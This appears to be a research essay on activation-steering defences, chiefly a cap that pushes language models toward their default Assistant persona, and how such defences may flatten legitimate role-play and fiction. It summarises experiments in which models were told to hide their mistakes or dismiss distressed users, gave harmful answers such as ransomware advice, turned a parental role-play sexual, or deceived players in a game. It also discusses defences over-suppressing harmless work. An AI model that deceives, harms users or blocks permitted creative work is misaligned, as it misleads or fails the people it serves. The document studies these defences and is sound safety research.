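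The cap acts on the model's position, whatever caused it, so it probably intervenes most in these four kinds of conversation. Intervening makes sense in some of them, because the uncapped models gave dangerous replies to distressed users in the replayed conversations. But most people who mention a bad day are not in danger, and most people who ask for an ironic narrator have no hidden purpose.

Studies of companion chatbots show some of the legitimate uses that these defences could disrupt. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how young people use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. They write a character's world and backstory into its system prompt, then play out scenes with it. One user's plot grew to the length of three books. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), teenagers used role-play to express difficult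 experiences and practise possible responses.

The second study also records harm from role-play. One user felt their everyday personality moving towards the persona they used in the app. Another set up a character as a parent figure, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. That user needed the model to stay in the parental role. A defence that returned the model to its assistant manner might have stopped the sexual messages, but it might also have ended the parental role-play.

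### Distance from the Assistant and harm

The case for intervening depends on how closely distance from the Assistant tracks harm. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model received one of 275 roles and answered one of 10 questions unrelated to the role. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions, such as one about its strategies for a successful ransomware attack. For each of the 2,750 openings, the researchers compared the model's position during its first reply with the share of harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

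The correlation between position and harm was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between openings. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. A distant position is a much less reliable sign of harm, because many distant roles are harmless. The angel, for example, is about as far from the Assistant as the more harmful demon.

A cap that measures only distance treats the angel and the demon the same way. In the imaginary model with the axis (0.8, 0.6) and a floor of 9, suppose the angel's activation is (3.8, 1.6) and the demon's is (2.6, 3.2). Both project to 4, so the cap adds 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) to each. The angel moves to (7.8, 4.6) and the demon to (6.6, 6.2). The difference between them is (1.2, −1.6) before and after the cap is applied.

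The harmless character has therefore moved exactly as far as the harmful one, and the difference between the demon and the angel remains. A more selective defence could act only on the direction that separates harmful characters from harmless ones, but someone would first have to decide which characters are harmful. The cap needs no such list, which is one of its attractions.

The best evidence against this objection is the insider-trading replay, in which the capped Qwen kept playing the broker without giving the harmful advice. Constant steering towards the Assistant had a similar effect on Llama. When a prompt told the model to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, it recommended vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to the regulator with it.

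So pushing the model towards the Assistant doesn't simply switch role-play off, but these examples don't show how well it plays the role. An extremist character who recommends writing to the regulator is safe but unconvincing, and a novelist may need a character with repellent views without needing usable instructions.

Even without a cap, models portray characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral, according to *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a benchmark of villain role-play. The paper attributes this to safety training, which discourages the deceit and cruelty that make a villain believable. A cap would push models further in the same direction.

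The effect of steering can also depend on the role the model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B, learned from the default Assistant's choices, that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. Steering along it seemed to make the model more evil when it was playing an evil character and more contrarian when it was playing a contrarian. With no character assigned, the same steering didn't measurably change how evil the model was. This direction is not the Assistant Axis, so the result doesn't predict what the cap would do. But it does mean that testing the cap on three or four roles couldn't settle how much it would degrade the others.

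### What suppressing immersion does to a character

*Many Are My Names* gives the closest view of how pushing a model towards the Assistant might affect fiction. The researchers compared Gemma 3 4B answering as the Assistant, writing a story, and playing one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy). They used sparse autoencoders on 42,500 samples to find features whose activity differed between these settings. They then strengthened and suppressed each feature while the model answered 12 test prompts. A second model described the effects, and its judgements matched a human annotator's about 92% of the time.

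Two features stood out, one that switches on when a user asks for a story or assigns a role, and another that stays active while a character is speaking. The second was active in 100% of the story samples and at least 97.5% of the samples for three of the four characters, but only 4.3% of the Assistant samples. It was active in 45% of the samples for the fourth character, an English teacher, who was the most like the Assistant. The researchers call the state that goes with these features Immersive Simulation Mode.

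Suppressing the features brought back the Assistant's voice and flattened the characters. Asked to play Lyra, an elven archivist, the unmodified model described adjusting its spectacles, mentioned a scent of old parchment and explained its clan's connection to the forest. With the second feature suppressed, its reply began, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." A story about the last robot on an abandoned space station lost its atmospheric opening and began with a statement that it was a short story. The researchers compare the result to the Assistant trying to portray a character, rather than the character speaking.

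Suppressing these features also moved the model towards the Assistant along a direction much like the Assistant Axis. That makes it plausible that the cap would flatten fiction too, but it doesn't prove it, for two reasons:

- The researchers changed the features and watched the axis, whereas the cap changes the axis and may leave the features alone. Both features are in layer 9 of 34, about a quarter of the way through the model, while the caps on Qwen and Llama begin about 70% of the way through. A cap that late can't alter what earlier layers have already computed for the same token. It can affect them only through the words that the model goes on to write.
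- The steering was strong, at twice each feature's peak activity. Many of the cap's corrections are probably small nudges.

The study also suggests that the cost may differ between role-play and storytelling. When the model played one of the four characters, many of the Assistant's features remained active. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character. Such features were almost absent from story characters. A character in a companion chat may therefore lose less than a character in a novel when the model is pushed towards the Assistant.

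Emotional users can trigger the immersive state without asking for role-play. The second feature was active in up to 23% of samples in which the user expressed stress, and in about 6% of those with a playful user. One user jokingly called the model a wise digital oracle and asked it to settle an office dispute over a shared drive. The model replied in character and described adjusting its digital spectacles. With the feature suppressed, it offered equally useful help in its ordinary manner but didn't play along with the joke.

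In a small follow-up, the researchers held 12 emotional and 12 neutral ten-turn conversations with Gemma and with Llama 3.1 8B. In the emotional ones, Gemma entered the immersive state at once, while Llama started at zero, reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn and stayed there. Neither model entered the state in the neutral conversations. A defence that suppressed it would therefore hardly affect a neutral chat, but could be active throughout an emotional one.

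### Steering over many turns

The flattened replies in that study were short, so they don't show how steering affects a long conversation. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this for honesty and compassion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts telling them to conceal their mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress, and then tried to steer them back.

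For each trait, they collected good and bad replies to 50 prompts and trained a simple classifier to separate them by their activations. The classifier supplies a direction d of length one and a boundary m. Tokens whose projection ρ falls below m look dishonest or dismissive. The researchers compared three ways of correcting them:

Fixed: h ← h + α · g · d

Target projection: h ← h + (s − ρ) · d, if ρ < m

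Mirror projection: h ← h + 2α · (m − ρ) · d, if ρ < m

Here h is the token's activation, α is the strength and g is the gap between the average projections of good and bad replies. The target s is the good replies' average plus α times their standard deviation. Fixed steering pushes every token equally, like the constant steering described earlier. The other two do not change tokens at or above the boundary.

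Suppose the boundary is 5, good replies average 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and bad replies average 3. The gap is then 4, and three tokens would move as follows, with a cap for comparison:

| Original projection | Fixed (α = 1) | Target (α = 2) | Mirror (α = 1) | Cap with a floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Target projection moves a token just below the boundary a long way but leaves a token just above it unchanged. Mirror projection and the cap move tokens near the boundary only slightly. Herbster and colleagues used much higher strengths than those in the example, up to 36 for target projection and 4 for mirror projection. At those strengths, the token at 4.5 would move to 25 under target projection and to 8.5 under mirror projection.

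The table shows their results on Llama. A judge model scored the trait and the coherence of the language from 0 to 100. The last column for each trait is the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where the unsteered model got 82.2:

| | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Bad instructions, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
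| Fixed | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target projection | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

Mirror projection recovered the least honesty and compassion but did the least damage to general knowledge. Target projection lost 16 points on Llama under honesty steering because the activations of ordinary test questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method corrected neutral text as if it were dishonest. On Qwen, such overlap did not cause this problem, and the loss was at most 0.6 points.

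Any method with a threshold runs this risk, including the cap, whose floor is close to the Assistant's average. The cap changes tokens near the floor only slightly, which may be one reason its ability scores held up.

Steering the whole context also worked much better than steering only the model's replies, as the latter brought honesty back to between 38 and 42. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to answer. Lu and colleagues' cap also acts on every token, and a harmless character description usually sits in the same system prompt. If that explanation is right, the cap may weaken a harmless character too before the model starts to answer.

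For the long conversations, two copies of the same model talked to each other, one as the steered assistant and the other as an unsteered user. The honesty test had 20 five-turn conversations in which the assistant tried to hide a failure with several parts, and the user asked about one part per turn. Some scenarios came from real scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The compassion test had 40 ten-turn conversations in which the user was emotionally overwhelmed and wanted support.

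All three methods kept restoring the trait from turn to turn, and they preserved coherence in the honesty test. In the longer compassion test, coherence held up with the target and mirror methods but declined with fixed steering.

The methods differed more clearly in how much repetition they caused. Herbster and colleagues counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and sequences of four words or word fragments that had already appeared in the conversation. Both counts rise in any long conversation, but fixed steering added the most repetition, target projection less and mirror projection least. Fixed steering also made single replies more repetitive in the compassion test, where the share of repeated sequences rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. The coherence score covers fluency, structure, grammar and relevance, so a reply can score well and still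 reuse phrases from the week before, which someone who talks to the same character every evening would notice.

All these conversations began with malicious instructions, so the steering always had something to correct. Herbster and colleagues didn't steer any long conversations with ordinary instructions, which most users would have. The repetition figures therefore suggest a risk to legitimate conversations but don't measure it.

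Herbster and colleagues' experiment with the game *Among Us* comes closer to measuring how much steering impairs role-play. In the game, a few impostors must deceive the other players to win. When they steered the two impostors, both played by Llama, towards honesty, the impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with target projection and to 20% with mirror projection. They count this as a success, because the steering suppressed deception that nobody had explicitly prompted.

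But the game requires deception and harms nobody, so the same figures also show how thoroughly steering can spoil a harmless role. The researchers attribute the whole drop to honesty because, they say, these two methods don't measurably reduce the model's abilities. That is hard to reconcile with the 16 points the model lost on general knowledge when target projection used the same honesty direction. With mirror projection it lost only about three points, so that method's 20% is less likely to reflect reduced ability.

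### The missing measurement

The cap preserved overall performance on four ability tests, but none of them, not even EQ-Bench, measures how well a model stays in character or writes fiction. No one appears to have published scores for a capped model on a role-play, companion or creative-writing benchmark, and there is no known study of people using one for these purposes, so we can't assume that the cap does them little harm.

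The testing of other defences has a similar gap, because over-refusal tests such as XSTest consist of single prompts. They wouldn't show what happens to a detective novel when SafeEnd adds a refusal after every message, or how a model's work with a poet changes when the A-anchor, which states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, is added.

Benchmarks for a proper test already exist. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) lists several that measure whether a model stays true to an assigned character, including RoleLLM, CharacterEval, CharacterBench, PersonaGym and RAIDEN. Researchers could run them on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with the cap on and off, using Lu and colleagues' published settings. The characters should include some close to the Assistant, such as a teacher, some distant but harmless ones, such as a ghost or an angel, and some villains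 in plainly fictional scenes. A large drop in scores for the ghost and the angel would mean that the cap was suppressing harmless characters along with harmful ones.

Testing long conversations requires simulated users. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots reinforce one-sided attachments, gives the model that plays the user a name, an age, a background, a way of writing and a fixed number of turns. The same approach would work for simulating a novelist, someone using a companion chatbot or someone talking through a bad week.

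The simulated users need checking, because models that play users can sound like assistants. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) uses steering to study this problem. Since a model's position depends heavily on the latest message, a simulated user who wrote like an assistant would probably keep the model near its default and make the cap seem less harmful to legitimate conversations than it is.

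Testing a cap also requires running an uncapped model for the same number of turns, because assigned characters tend to fade anyway, as the studies cited in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* found. Only the difference between the two models at each turn counts against the defence. If an uncapped model's score for staying in character fell from 80 to 60 and a capped model's fell from 70 to 45, the cap would have lowered the score by 10 points at the start and 15 at the end.

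No single score would capture what the defences cost in role-play. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) offers a practical way to measure whether a model keeps to its role, by counting the share of replies that break the character's instructions in mildly adversarial chats. That share fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions of its model. But this measure would miss a capped model that follows every instruction and still plays a dull character.

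Steering often changes behaviours other than its target. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs. Most of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. The test should therefore track length, detail and repetition separately, and include blind comparisons by people who regularly write fiction or talk to companion characters. Lu and colleagues also suggest comparing steered and unsteered replies side by side and running a study with human users.

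The same conversations should also contain harmful requests, some of them made late and in character, so that researchers can compare any loss of character with the gain in safety. They should also test refusal steering, tuned to stop the same share of those requests as the cap. Bosco and Srinivasan found that suppressing a persona direction alone barely reduced harmful answers, so a defence can weaken a character without making the model much safer. If the cap and refusal steering stopped equally many harmful requests but the capped model played its characters worse, a company running a storytelling service would have good reason to choose refusal steering.
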